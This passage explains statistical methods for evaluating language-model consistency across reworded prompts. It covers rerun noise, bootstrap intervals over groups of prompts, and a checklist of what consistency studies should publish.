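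False links can't account for most of that gap. Annotators disagreed with the filter on 2% of the TruthfulQA pairs they checked. If all of those were bad rewordings, about 4% of the comparisons between two wordings would involve a bad one, so false links could add at most about 4 points to the gap.

Noise between reruns matters more for consistent models. It remains even when the evaluator turns off random sampling, because the software that runs a model can still give slightly different results each time. When Faghih and colleagues reran GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K with sampling off, its verdict on the original wording changed for 1.0% of questions. In their July study, the same model's mismatch rate on that benchmark was 2.66%, or 1.35% with GPT-5 as a second judge. Rerun noise may therefore explain a substantial part of the lower figure.

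### Intervals for pairs that share a prompt

Eight wordings of one question make 28 pairs, and one odd wording can cause seven of them to fail together. With 100 questions, there are 2,800 pairs. At a violation rate of 5%, the usual formula gives a margin of error of ±0.8 points because it treats the pairs as independent. The correct margin is somewhere between that and ±4.3 points, which is what it would be if all 28 pairs from a question always passed or failed together.

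A bootstrap over groups of prompts gives a 95% interval for the corrected score without a formula. The evaluator puts all wordings of a question in one group, then draws groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Each drawn group keeps all its pairs, answers and human labels. The evaluator recalculates p, d_N, d_E and the corrected score from the drawn groups, and repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the corrected scores forms the interval, which includes the uncertainty in both the correction and the original score. Faghih and colleagues resample whole questions in this way, and Kim and colleagues resample whole papers.

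To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same draws for both. If entailment links join hundreds of questions into one chain, grouping by event or topic is more practical, but the interval will be unreliable if there are only a few large groups.

### What to publish about the pairs

Fiedler ends with a checklist for studies that use model judges. It asks for the estimator, the judge's error rates with intervals, and whether the models share one set of error rates. A report on consistency needs similar information about its pairs:

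- the relation and constraint for each pair, with the assumptions that the link depends on;
- where the prompts came from, how the evaluator found or wrote the pairs, and the models, instructions and thresholds that filtered them;
- the number of accepted and rejected pairs that annotators checked, and how many of each they judged to be in the relation, with near misses counted separately;
- D before any correction, next to d_E with its interval, and the values of p and d_N behind it, by topic and by model where they differ;
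- how often answers to the identical prompt disagreed, and how many times the evaluator asked;
- the unit that the bootstrap resampled;
- the prompts, labels and answers themselves, so that other people can relabel a doubtful pair and recalculate the score.

Faghih and colleagues published their wordings, judge instructions and full model answers, so anyone can check the pairs behind their scores.

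In the running example, precision is known only to lie between 0.92 and 0.98, so the model's true inconsistency rate on equivalent pairs is known only to be roughly 3% to 7%. A comparison between models can be more exact, because the same precision p applies to both. If two models have the same d_N and their measured rates differ by 2 points, their true rates differ by 2.0 to 2.2 points for any p in that range, apart from sampling error.
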